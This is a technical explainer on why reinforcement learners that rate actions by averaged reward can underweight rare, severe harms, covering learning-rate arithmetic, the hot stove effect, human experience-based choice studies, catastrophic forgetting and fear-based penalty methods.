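# How averaging hides rare severe harms in reinforcement learning

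## Rewards, learned values and the running example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over time it comes to favor actions that earn more reward. The word "reward" comes from psychology and neuroscience (ACM, 2025). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for work on the field's foundations that began in the 1980s. Reinforcement learning produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. The second phase of ChatGPT's training also uses reinforcement learning, with human feedback.

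A designer who wants the program to avoid some harm usually attaches a negative reward to it. This can fail when the harm is rare and severe, because most learners rate an action by some average of the rewards that have followed it. An action that brings a small reward nearly every time and does great damage once in a long while can keep a good average. That average is sometimes wrong, and even when it is accurate it can be a poor guide to what the learner should do.

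### Policies, values and prediction errors

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The expected sum is the average of all the totals the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Many learners also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead.

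To pursue this goal, many learners keep an action value for each action in each situation, which estimates the total future reward that follows from taking that action there. Psychologists use the same idea for people. In *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, Yamamori and Robinson (2023) separate the value of a situation, such as how likely a shock is when a light is on, from the value of an action in it, such as how likely a shock is if the person presses a button. A learner can learn that a situation is dangerous before it learns which action makes it so.

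A learner updates its estimate of a value by adding a fraction of the prediction error, which is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. That fraction is the learning rate. Yamamori and Robinson code an electric shock as −1, so someone who expects 0 and gets a shock has a prediction error of −1. With a learning rate of 0.3, which they use in a simulation, three shocks in a row lower the expectation from 0 to −0.3, then −0.51, then −0.657. Each shock changes the expectation less than the one before because the prediction error is smaller.

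Learners also have to explore. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, and since it normally gets evidence only about actions it takes, it may never correct an estimate that starts too low. Under the common ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, the learner picks an action at random with some small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. Another common method, Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value, and a "temperature" setting controls how sharply it rises. Murphy compares the two for a pair of actions, with ε at 0.1 and the temperature at 1. When the estimates are 5.10 and 4.90, the ε-greedy learner takes the better action 95% of the time and the Boltzmann learner 55%. When they are 9 and 1, the ε-greedy learner still takes the better action 95% of the time, while the Boltzmann learner takes it almost always.

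Both rules use only estimated values. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they try.

### Two ways to update a value

The simplest estimate of an action's value is the plain average of every reward it has brought. The learner doesn't need to store those rewards. It keeps the current estimate V and a count n, and when the nth reward r arrives it computes

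V ← V + (1/n)(r − V)

The term in the second bracket is the prediction error. The learning rate is 1/n, so it shrinks with each reward, and the thousandth reward moves the estimate by a thousandth of the error. This sample-average rule gives every reward equal weight, however old, and the estimate converges to the true mean if the problem stays the same.

The other basic rule holds the learning rate fixed at some number α between 0 and 1:

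V ← V + α(r − V)

This change looks small, but it alters how much each past reward counts. The estimate is a weighted average in which the newest reward has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), and a reward from k updates ago α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.1, the weights are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. The latest seven rewards carry just over half of the total weight, and a reward from a hundred updates ago carries less than three millionths of it. With α = 0.01, half the weight falls on the latest 69 rewards. Whatever the value of α, the estimate never quite settles, because each new reward keeps moving it.

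Designers often want this, because many problems change during learning. In the simulation by Yamamori and Robinson, a cue brings a shock 80% of the time in the first half of the task and 20% in the second. At the end, a sample average would be about −0.5, which is wrong for both halves. A constant learning rate of 0.3 puts 97% of the weight on the new conditions within ten trials of the switch. The rule can follow a change because it discards old evidence, including evidence of a rare harm.

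In a problem with many steps, the learner replaces r in these formulas with the reward plus the discounted value of the situation it reaches. Q-learning, a standard method, uses the value of the best action available there. The pattern of weighting stays the same. Old rewards lose weight only when the learner updates a value, however much time passes. If the learner keeps its values in a table with one entry per action, an action it doesn't take keeps its old value indefinitely.

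### A safe action and a risky one

The running example has one situation and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.2. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.999 and a reward of −L with probability 0.001. Problems like this, in which the learner's choices never change its situation, are called bandits. In a bandit, an action's value is its mean reward because there are no future situations to consider.

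For the risky action, that mean is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L, which equals the safe action's 0.2 when L is 799. The risky action has the higher mean only when L is below 799. Two values of L, one below 799 and one above, are enough for what follows.

| | L = 500 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the risky action | 0.499 | −1.001 |
| Mean reward of the safe action | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Action with the higher mean | risky | safe |
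| Expected total from a million risky choices | 499,000 | −1,001,000 |
| Total from a million safe choices | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The two versions look identical in 999 rounds out of 1,000, because the risky action gives a reward of 1 and nothing else happens. A learner can tell which version it faces only from the remaining round.

Suppose a learner takes the risky action a thousand times, perhaps in a simulator, with L = 2,000, and meets the harm exactly once. The sample-average rule gives the true mean, −1.001, regardless of when the harm occurs. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate depends heavily on the timing. If the harm comes last, the estimate drops from about 1 to −199.1. If a hundred ordinary rewards follow the harm, the estimate returns to 0.995. Neither estimate is close to the true mean, even though both come from the same thousand outcomes in a different order.

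Exploration can also cause harm, even when the learner's estimates are perfect. With L = 2,000 and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy learner that favours the safe action still takes the risky one in 5% of rounds, causing the harm about once in 20,000 rounds. A Boltzmann learner at temperature 1 causes it more often, about once in 4,300 rounds, because the gap between the safe action's value of 0.2 and the risky action's −1.001 is small at that temperature, so it takes the risky action 23% of the time.

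### A wrong estimate, a lost estimate and a wrong objective

Take a learner that acts greedily on its estimates and keeps choosing the risky action. What has gone wrong depends on L.

With L = 2,000 the fault must lie in the estimate, since a learner with the correct mean would switch to the safe action. One possibility is that the estimate has never been right. Until the first harm arrives, every risky choice has paid 1, and the sample average is exactly 1. The learner has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a record that leaves out the one outcome that matters. The remedy is better evidence, which means more samples or a deliberate search for the harmful cases. (More samples do not help if the training code shrinks large penalties before the learner receives them. If the code cuts the loss of 2,000 to a loss of 1, the learner will arrive at a mean of 0.998 and stay there.)

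The other possibility is that the learner once had the estimate roughly right, or at least low enough to keep it away from the risky action, and then lost it. A constant learning rate can cause this as soon as exploration brings the learner back to the risky action for a run of ordinary rewards. Neural networks can also lose the estimate because all their estimates share the same internal weights, so training on one situation can change the values of others. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) contrasts learners that use tables, which do not forget in this way, with networks, which do once dangerous situations have almost vanished from their training data. The learner therefore needs some way to retain what it has learned. More ordinary experience will not restore a lost estimate and may make it worse, because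 999 in 1,000 new outcomes pull the value up towards 1.

None of this applies when L = 500. The correct mean is 0.499, the learner that takes the risky action is doing what its designer asked, and better sampling or a longer memory will only make it take that action more reliably. If the outcome is unacceptable, the objective is wrong. García and Fernández call the usual objective "risk-neutral" because it does not account for the spread of outcomes around the mean, and note that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses. They reproduce a small example that Heger published in 1994, in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and the other 310, leaving out a small term common to both. In the worst case the first policy returns 44 and the second still returns 310. The risk-neutral learner chooses the first policy because its expected return is higher.

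Researchers are still working on this problem. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that learners trained on expected reward remain vulnerable to rare catastrophes. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) tests planning methods on five problems designed so that the action with the best mean is not the one with the best results in the worst cases. One is a road network where the highways are usually quick and cheap but carry a small risk of a crash with an extreme penalty, much like the L = 500 version of the running example.

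One could reply that if 0.499 leads to the wrong choice, the designer should have set the penalty for the harm at 2,000 instead of 500. This reply rests on Sutton's "reward hypothesis", quoted by Murphy, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Raising the penalty works in the running example, since any L above 799 makes the safe action better on average. But the learner must then estimate a mean that depends even more heavily on one outcome in a thousand, so the designer relies more on sampling and memory. A fixed penalty per event also may not be able to express every goal. Someone who could absorb one loss of 500 but would be ruined by two cares about the running total, so the penalty for the second loss depends on whether the first has already happened. Murphy concludes that whether the hypothesis holds depends on what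 one means by "goals and purposes".

García and Fernández make a related distinction between uncertainty from the world's randomness and uncertainty from the learner's ignorance of the world's true parameters. Wrong and lost estimates fall under ignorance. The L = 500 version involves only randomness, because the harm still occurs once in a thousand rounds even if the learner knows every probability exactly. The survey also sorts methods by whether they change the objective or change how the learner explores. These two categories cover a wrong objective and part of the problem of wrong estimates, but there is no separate category for forgetting.

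In an example this small, one can find the fault by giving the learner the exact mean of each action. With L = 2,000, it switches to the safe action, and one can check a log of its earlier estimates to see whether they were ever close to the exact means. With L = 500, it keeps taking the risky action. This test is seldom possible in real systems because nobody knows the exact means, and a single system can have more than one of these faults at once. The remedy for one fault also doesn't fix the others. For example, a learner that judges each action by its worst outcome so far will still take the risky action if it has only ever received payments of 1 from it.

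## Why an estimate stays too high before a rare harm and soon after it

When the harm reduces reward by 2,000, the risky action yields about 1.2 less per round on average than the safe one. A learner that relies only on its own outcomes can take thousands of rounds to learn this. If it also weights recent outcomes heavily, it can learn this and then lose the information within a few dozen rounds.

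### Before the first harm

If each try has a 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of getting through n tries without one is 0.999^n. That is about 50% for 693 tries and 37% for 1,000, and it doesn't drop below 5% until 2,995. During a run without harm, every reward is 1, so the sample average stays at 1, and a constant learning rate of 0.1 brings the estimate very close to 1 within a few dozen tries. The rewards don't vary during such a run, so measuring their spread doesn't reveal the risk either.

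A learner's chance of missing the harm depends on how many tries it makes relative to how rare the harm is. Suppose the harm were ten times rarer and ten times as large, so that one try in 10,000 brought a loss of 20,000. The mean would hardly change, but 90% of learners would complete 1,000 tries without encountering the harm.

*Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, describes the same difficulty in estimating a tiny probability by counting hits, since the count is more likely than not to be zero. Its measure of this difficulty is the relative error, which is the standard deviation of a single observation divided by the probability. For a probability of 0.001, the relative error is about 32, and the required number of samples grows with its square, which is about 1,000. Chebyshev's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution with a finite variance, then guarantees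 a 95% chance that the estimate is within 50% of the true probability after about 80,000 samples.

A learner that only has to rank two actions needs far fewer. After n tries that include k harms, the sample average is

V = 1 − 2,001k/n

The estimate is above 0.2 whenever the learner has had more than about 2,501 tries per harm. So a learner that meets its first harm after 3,000 harmless tries has an estimate of 0.33 and still prefers the risky action. Its average counts the harm in full but also includes the 3,000 lucky tries before it.

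Suppose a large group of learners each take the risky action a fixed number of times. After 2,501 tries, only the 8% that have had no harm rate it above the safe action. One try later the share jumps to 29%, because a single harm no longer pulls the average below 0.2. The share jumps again near 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 tries, but to lower peaks of 12%, 6% and 3%. The sample average does settle on the right answer, but a learner has caused about ten harms by the time it has taken the risky action 10,000 times.

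### After a harm, with a constant learning rate

The drop to −199.1 that a harm causes at a learning rate of 0.1 puts the risky action far below the safe one, but not for long. Each clean repeat removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after k clean repeats the estimate is

V = 1 − 200.1 × 0.9^k

After 44 clean tries in a row following a harm, the estimate is above the true mean of −1.001. After 53, it is above 0.2, and the learner ranks the risky action first again. The harm comes once in 1,000 tries, so the chance that the last 53 were all clean is 0.999^53, or about 95%. If something keeps the learner taking the risky action, it therefore ranks the two actions in the wrong order about 95% of the time.

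A smaller learning rate gives older outcomes more weight in the estimate, which changes the results considerably. The figures below are for a learner that has been taking the risky action for a long time.

| Learning rate | Drop when a harm arrives | Share of the time above the true mean of −1.001 | Share of the time above the safe action's 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200.1 | 96% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 79% | 72% |
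| 0.001 | 2.0 | 56% | 22% |

The estimate depends mostly on the most recent tries, and their number is roughly one divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, that window is about ten tries, so a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries is nearly always outside it. At 0.001, the window is about as long as the average gap between harms, but the estimate still gives the wrong ranking more than a fifth of the time.

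### A correct mean and a misleading typical value

The long-run average of the estimate is exactly −1.001 at every learning rate in the table. With a rate of 0.1, each harm lowers the estimate by 200.1 at first, and this shortfall shrinks to 180.1 on the next try, 162.1 on the one after, and so on. The shortfalls add up to 2,001, or 2.001 per try over the 1,000 tries between harms, so the average is 1 − 2.001 = −1.001.

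So the estimate is right on average even though it is too high 96% of the time, because those overestimates are small, at most about 2. In the other 4% of the time the estimate is too low, sometimes by almost 200, which balances them out. The median estimate equals 1 to many decimal places.

The sample average behaves the same way while samples are small. If many learners get 100 tries each, about 90% of them end with an estimate of 1, about 9% have had one harm and end with −19.01, and a few have had more than one and end lower still. The mean across all of them is −1.001. The estimator is unbiased, but hardly any learner has an estimate near that mean. Each learner chooses the action with the larger of its own estimates, so the very low estimates of a few other learners don't correct the choices of the 90%.

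Overestimates are more common than underestimates when the number of harms a learner sees has a skewed distribution. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give the skewness of the number of times an event of probability p occurs in N tries as (1 − 2p)/√(Np(1 − p)). For the running example, it is about 1 at 1,000 tries and about 0.1 at 100,000. As the skewness shrinks, overestimates and underestimates become equally common. At 1,000 tries, 37% of learners have seen no harm, so their estimates are too high. Another 37% have seen exactly one, which matches the true rate, and 26% have seen two or more, so their estimates are too low.

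These calculations assume that the learner judges the risky action on that action's record alone. If it faced 100 similar actions and tried each 30 times, any one action would have a 97% chance of a clean record, but the pooled record of 3,000 tries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harm. A learner that generalises from one action to the others could therefore avoid an action that has never caused harm, but only if it doesn't keep a separate table entry for each action. The calculations also assume that nobody oversamples the harm to make sure the learner encounters it, and that the learner keeps taking the action after the harm occurs, which greedy learners don't do.

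### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the corresponding bias in learning the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat actions that have gone well, so they correct overestimates through further trials, but they stop trying actions they underestimate, and those errors remain. This biases learners against risky and unfamiliar alternatives even if they don't dislike risk.

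A greedy learner with a learning rate of 0.1 switches to the safe action after the first harm, which takes its estimate for the risky action to −199.1. It therefore never makes the 53 clean repeats that would bring the estimate back up. The switch is the right choice, even though the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 200. With L = 500, the same switch is a mistake, because the risky action is now better on average. The first harm takes the estimate to −49.1, and the learner gives up an average of 0.299 per round from then on. A greedy learner that uses a sample average does somewhat better, because a long clean record reduces the effect of a single harm. But if the first harm comes within 626 tries, which has a probability of 47%, that learner also abandons the better action permanently.

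Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that estimates can be too low on average even if a poor first impression only reduces further trials rather than ending them. In his example, rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first average is 1, the ten new samples bring it down to an expected 1/6. If it is −1, the single new sample moves it only to an expected −2/3. Across many learners, the mean final estimate is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners end below 0. Denrell proves that the mean estimate is too low for any reward distribution, so long as better first impressions lead to more samples. He proves the same for a constant learning rate that starts from an unbiased estimate. The bias in a plain average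 disappears as samples accumulate.

He also considers Bayesian learners, which start from a correct prior and allow for the size of their samples. Their beliefs are right on average, but in the bell-curve case most of these learners still end up with estimates that are too low. In one of his simulations with noisier rewards, 57.7% did.

For rare harms, this result and the earlier one, in which most learners were too optimistic, can both be true of the same group. Suppose each learner tries the L = 2,000 action 100 times, then 100 times more if its average is above 0.2 and once more if it isn't. The mean of the final estimates is about −1.89, below the true −1.001, as Denrell's theorem requires. Yet 82% of the learners have never encountered the harm and hold an estimate of exactly 1. Denrell's further result, that a majority of averages end too low, doesn't apply here because it assumes rewards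 that are symmetric around their mean, and rewards with a rare severe harm are far from symmetric. The hot stove effect makes the minority that have encountered the harm more pessimistic for longer, but it doesn't affect learners that haven't yet encountered it.

Most practical learners explore, which places them between the greedy case and endless sampling. After a harm, for example, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and L = 2,000 avoids the risky action except in the 5% of rounds when exploration picks it. The 53 clean repeats therefore take roughly 1,100 rounds. The learner then prefers the risky action again, takes it in 95% of rounds, and causes the next harm after about another 1,050. It causes a harm about once in 2,000 rounds overall, roughly ten times as often as the same learner with correct values. Exploration is the usual protection against the hot stove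 effect, but here it supplies the clean repeats that raise the estimate again. Denrell and March noted more generally that measures that protect a learner from rejecting good alternatives too early also make it more likely to persist with bad ones.

### How people choose from experience

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, mostly with small sums of money. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could draw free sample outcomes from each as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real. In each group, 25 students answered each of the six problems.

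| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of −32 | −3 for certain | −32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of −4 | −3 for certain | 0 (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
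| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

The second row is closest to the running example. Its gamble is the worse option, losing 3.2 on average compared with a certain loss of 3, but sampling doubled the share of students who took it. In every row, students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than students who read about it, though the difference in the fourth row was not statistically significant.

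The students had sampled very little, with a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. This affected their choices. All 12 students who saw the −32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Hertwig and colleagues also found signs of recency, the tendency for recent draws to count for more. The average rewards in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

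Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents can disagree about a risk because they learned about it differently. A parent who looks up a childhood vaccine reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The doctor knows the figure too, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure. Animals can't read about risks, so all their choices rest on experience of some kind, including those of rats facing rare extreme losses. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which foraging bumblebees also behaved as if rare outcomes were rarer than they were.

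### How much small samples explain

Students who never drew the −32 had no reason to fear it, so it is a little odd to say that they gave it too little weight. Fox and Hadar (2006) made this objection in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people choose between described risks, and it holds that they give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the 2004 data and found that the theory matched only 27% of the choices made after sampling when they applied it to the true probabilities, but 69% when they applied it to the frequencies each student had seen. That was slightly more than the 63% it matched for students who had read the odds. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed frequencies closely, with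 a median correlation of 0.97. On this view, people neglect rare events because their samples leave those events out, not because they have a special blindness to them.

The review by Wulff and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with about 45,000 choices from experience by 4,400 people. Small samples were indeed the largest cause of the difference between reading and sampling. People drew a median of 20 outcomes per problem and missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. The difference was about 20 percentage points when one option was certain, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It almost vanished on the simplest measure when both options were risky.

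But small samples were only part of the cause. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where the frequencies a person had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities. In five of the six problems with enough such cases, the difference between reading and sampling remained. Experiments that forced people to draw large samples, or matched the samples to the true odds, also left a difference, averaging 14.8 points, although results varied widely and some of these methods changed the task in other ways. Fox and Hadar's claim that sampling error accounts "almost entirely" for the difference fits the 2004 data better than the later data.

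Recency could explain the remainder, but Wulff and colleagues found it only in experiments that let people decide when to stop sampling. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the early and late halves predicted choices equally well. A constant learning rate should produce recency in both settings. People may instead stop once the latest draws seem to settle the matter, which would make late draws predictive even if the early ones hadn't faded. The human evidence therefore supports the argument about small samples better than the argument about forgetting. A machine with a constant learning rate does forget, because forgetting follows from the update rule.

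Free sampling also removes most of the hot stove effect, because a bad draw doesn't reduce earnings and so gives no reason to stop. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) made every draw count towards earnings. He had 42 students in Kyoto choose between two buttons 400 times in each of three problems, and showed them only the payoff of the button they had pressed. The first problem offered an 80% chance of 4 or a certain 3, so reliance on small samples favoured the gamble, while the hot stove effect favoured the sure payment. The students took the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Where the gamble was a 10% chance of 32, both effects worked against it, and students chose it 22% of the time, compared with 28% before. Fujikawa concluded that the hot stove effect is about as important as reliance on small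 samples. His evidence is fairly thin, because he compared two different groups of students and ran no condition that also showed what the other button would have paid. The averages also hide large differences between people. In the first problem, three students pressed the gamble button only once in 400 rounds, and one pressed it every time.

A simulation by Hao, Cabrera-Haro and colleagues (2022), in *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?*, isolates the effect of avoidance better. People in earlier experiments were quicker to learn which of two images was more likely to win points than which was less likely to lose them, even though the gains and losses had matching probabilities and amounts. A simple learner with a constant learning rate, fitted to the choices of 191 of these people, reproduced the difference. In one run, a single loss on the worse image cut the chance of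 choosing it again from 50% to 9%, so the learner got little further evidence about it. The difference shrank but remained when Hao and colleagues gave the learner the settings that earned the most points. Losses in that task were common, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A learner that avoids an option after one loss in a thousand tries has far less evidence to learn from.

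## How neural-network learners forget or shrink a harm

A table of values keeps its low estimate of a risky action for as long as the learner avoids that action, but a neural network can lose the estimate because updating its other estimates changes the same weights. After a harm, the learner avoids the danger, so it stops collecting data about it. Eventually almost nothing in the training data keeps the estimate low, and the policy can drift back to the risky action until the harm happens again.

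Storing old experience delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Many learners train on random draws from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A typical buffer has a fixed size and discards the oldest entries first, so a buffer with a million entries loses its last record of a harm a million steps after the harm last occurred. In a buffer that keeps everything, records of the harm become a smaller share of the entries as new ones are added. Suppose a learner meets ten harms in its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards. The harms make up one entry in 1,000 at that point and one in a million after ten million steps. If each update uses 32 random entries, a harm then turns up about once in 31,000 updates.

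### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues gave an early demonstration in a 2016 study, revised in 2018. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are Q-learners that use a neural network to estimate action values, on two small problems with known solutions.

In the first, Adventure Seeker, a player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and receives a reward equal to the new height. If the player goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to always moving right and kept falling.

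The second problem was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the pole up. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker to provoke this problem, so it shows that the problem can happen but doesn't show how common it is. Repeated failures also don't prove that missing data caused them, because Q-learning with neural networks can be unstable for other reasons.

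### Intrinsic fear

A remedy called intrinsic fear adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. The designer must be able to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened but needn't know what leads to it. When one occurs, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers of examples from each buffer. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep every example.

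The fear model's prediction then enters the target towards which the Q-learner moves its estimate. Lipton and colleagues write the target without a discount factor:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here s′ is the situation that the action leads to, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, and F(s′) is the fear model's prediction. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. At a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

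Equal sampling keeps dangerous states in the training data, but it also means F is not a true probability. Suppose one kind of state leads to a catastrophe once in 1,000 visits and fills the whole danger buffer and half of the safe buffer. A fully trained fear model would give it a score of 0.67, not 0.001. The designer has to allow for this when choosing λ.

The penalty changes what the learner maximises, so it could also reduce the reward the learner earns. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model. If the best policy without the penalty enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the best policy with the penalty earns at most λε less per step on average. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker, the same ε allows a loss of 0.4, a large part of the reward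 scale. The guarantee is also weak when a good policy must often operate close to danger, because ε is then large.

On Adventure Seeker, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole with a fear radius of five, some learners survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. When Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20, the learners with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN.

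Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Reward rose in all three. In Freeway, the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the learner with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Asteroids, the learner with intrinsic fear also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, the catastrophe rate stayed about the same, so higher reward doesn't show that a learner has become safer. They suggest that the learner may have traded lives for points, which a finite penalty permits.

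Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, drawing catastrophic states from memory more often than chance, but the learner did no better than the plain DQN. Oversampling should have helped if the only problem had been that catastrophes were too scarce in the data. They explain the failure by saying that the learner needs a danger zone that includes the states a few steps before a catastrophe, where it could still turn back. A record of the catastrophe covers only the final step, so the value estimates for those earlier states can still drift. They give no figures for this test, so one can't tell how heavily they oversampled.

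### Later learners that penalise the reward

Recent work has kept the penalty but changed how the learner estimates danger. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define fear as a weighted sum of the predicted safety cost and the uncertainty of the model that predicts it. Fear can therefore rise in an unfamiliar situation before any harm has occurred there. The learner subtracts λ times the fear from the value of the next situation, and λ rises automatically whenever average fear exceeds a target. If fear crosses a threshold, an expert takes over the driving and the learner imitates the expert.

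Hu and colleagues tested the method in 100 new traffic scenarios, based on recordings from the self-driving company Waymo and altered to be more dangerous. Their learner collided in 13.2% of the scenarios, compared with 29.0% for FNI-RL, an earlier driving method that also uses fear, and 43.8% for a standard learner. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *Brain-SAD* that FNI-RL subtracts a fear score that depends only on the current situation, not on what the action will lead to. Their own method estimates fear by simulating how nearby vehicles will move.

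The driving results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Hu and colleagues did not test the penalty without the expert takeovers, and FNI-RL differs in other ways, including training against an adversary. In another of their tests, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. The standard learner still collided late in training even though it had met this hazard repeatedly. A lack of recent examples can't explain that failure, so it isn't evidence of forgetting.

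A learned fear can also come from other people's warnings. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) consider environments where a fatal mistake ends the episode without any negative reward. They show the learner a few image sequences of danger in advance, and it then penalises itself when its recent observations match these examples. In a simulated walking task, it learned to avoid the fatal states without experiencing them first. The sensitivity of the fear response had to be set carefully, because some settings produced behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to an anxiety disorder.

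Other designs apply the penalty more selectively. *CRRL* (2026), a method for helping autonomous systems recover from difficulty, uses an estimated probability of failure to adjust the reward only during recovery. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate, measured relative to a reference action the learner could have taken instead.

Strong penalties can also make a learner too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes learners that receive heavy penalties early in training, explore little afterwards and settle for poor policies. Resetting the network is a known remedy for relying too much on early experience. In the paper's experiments, however, a DQN reset for this reason failed far more often during training, presumably because the reset also erased what it had learned about danger.

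### Whether current algorithms still forget

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three algorithms on four simulated parking tasks, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from fresh data. Drama builds a model of its environment and trains inside it. For both, success on the first task collapsed soon after the second began. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay buffer, kept its success on the first task until about step 1,250,000. Its buffer held a million entries, so data from the first task started to drop out at step 1,000,000.

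When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, each algorithm did about as well as it had on the tasks separately, so the networks were large enough for all four. They also tried to reduce forgetting in PPO by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points without the penalty and by 76 with the penalty at its best setting.

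These learners forgot after the experimenters changed the task. In the cycle that Lipton and colleagues described, the task stays the same and the learner's own improvement changes the data. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found the same cycle in language models. They used a training method that compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns only if some answers earn more reward than others. Once a model always answers a problem correctly, that problem stops contributing to training, much as a danger does once a learner avoids it.

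To isolate the effect, Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the models to imitate them. Some copies were trained on the answers in their original order and others in a shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. In the clearest case, a coding test, success rates ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below each problem's earlier peak, compared with 4.3 after shuffling. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced forgetting in all six.

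Ordinary training statistics can miss losses on tasks that are no longer in training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports on a coding agent whose training dropped some tasks partway through. Between steps 350 and 500, the agent's average reward on those tasks fell by 0.10 to 0.12, from about 0.95. The usual training statistic couldn't show this because it covered only the tasks still in use. Part of the loss came from badly formed output, not from lost knowledge of how to fix the code.

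All three studies measured lost skills rather than rare severe harms. The closest evidence is in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, where Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining limbs, and a robot arm to avoid tipping over a coffee mug while its tasks changed. Existing methods generally failed to both respect the safety limits and remember earlier conditions. Current algorithms still forget what their training data no longer contains. They probably forget rare catastrophes in the same way, but the recent evidence for this is indirect.

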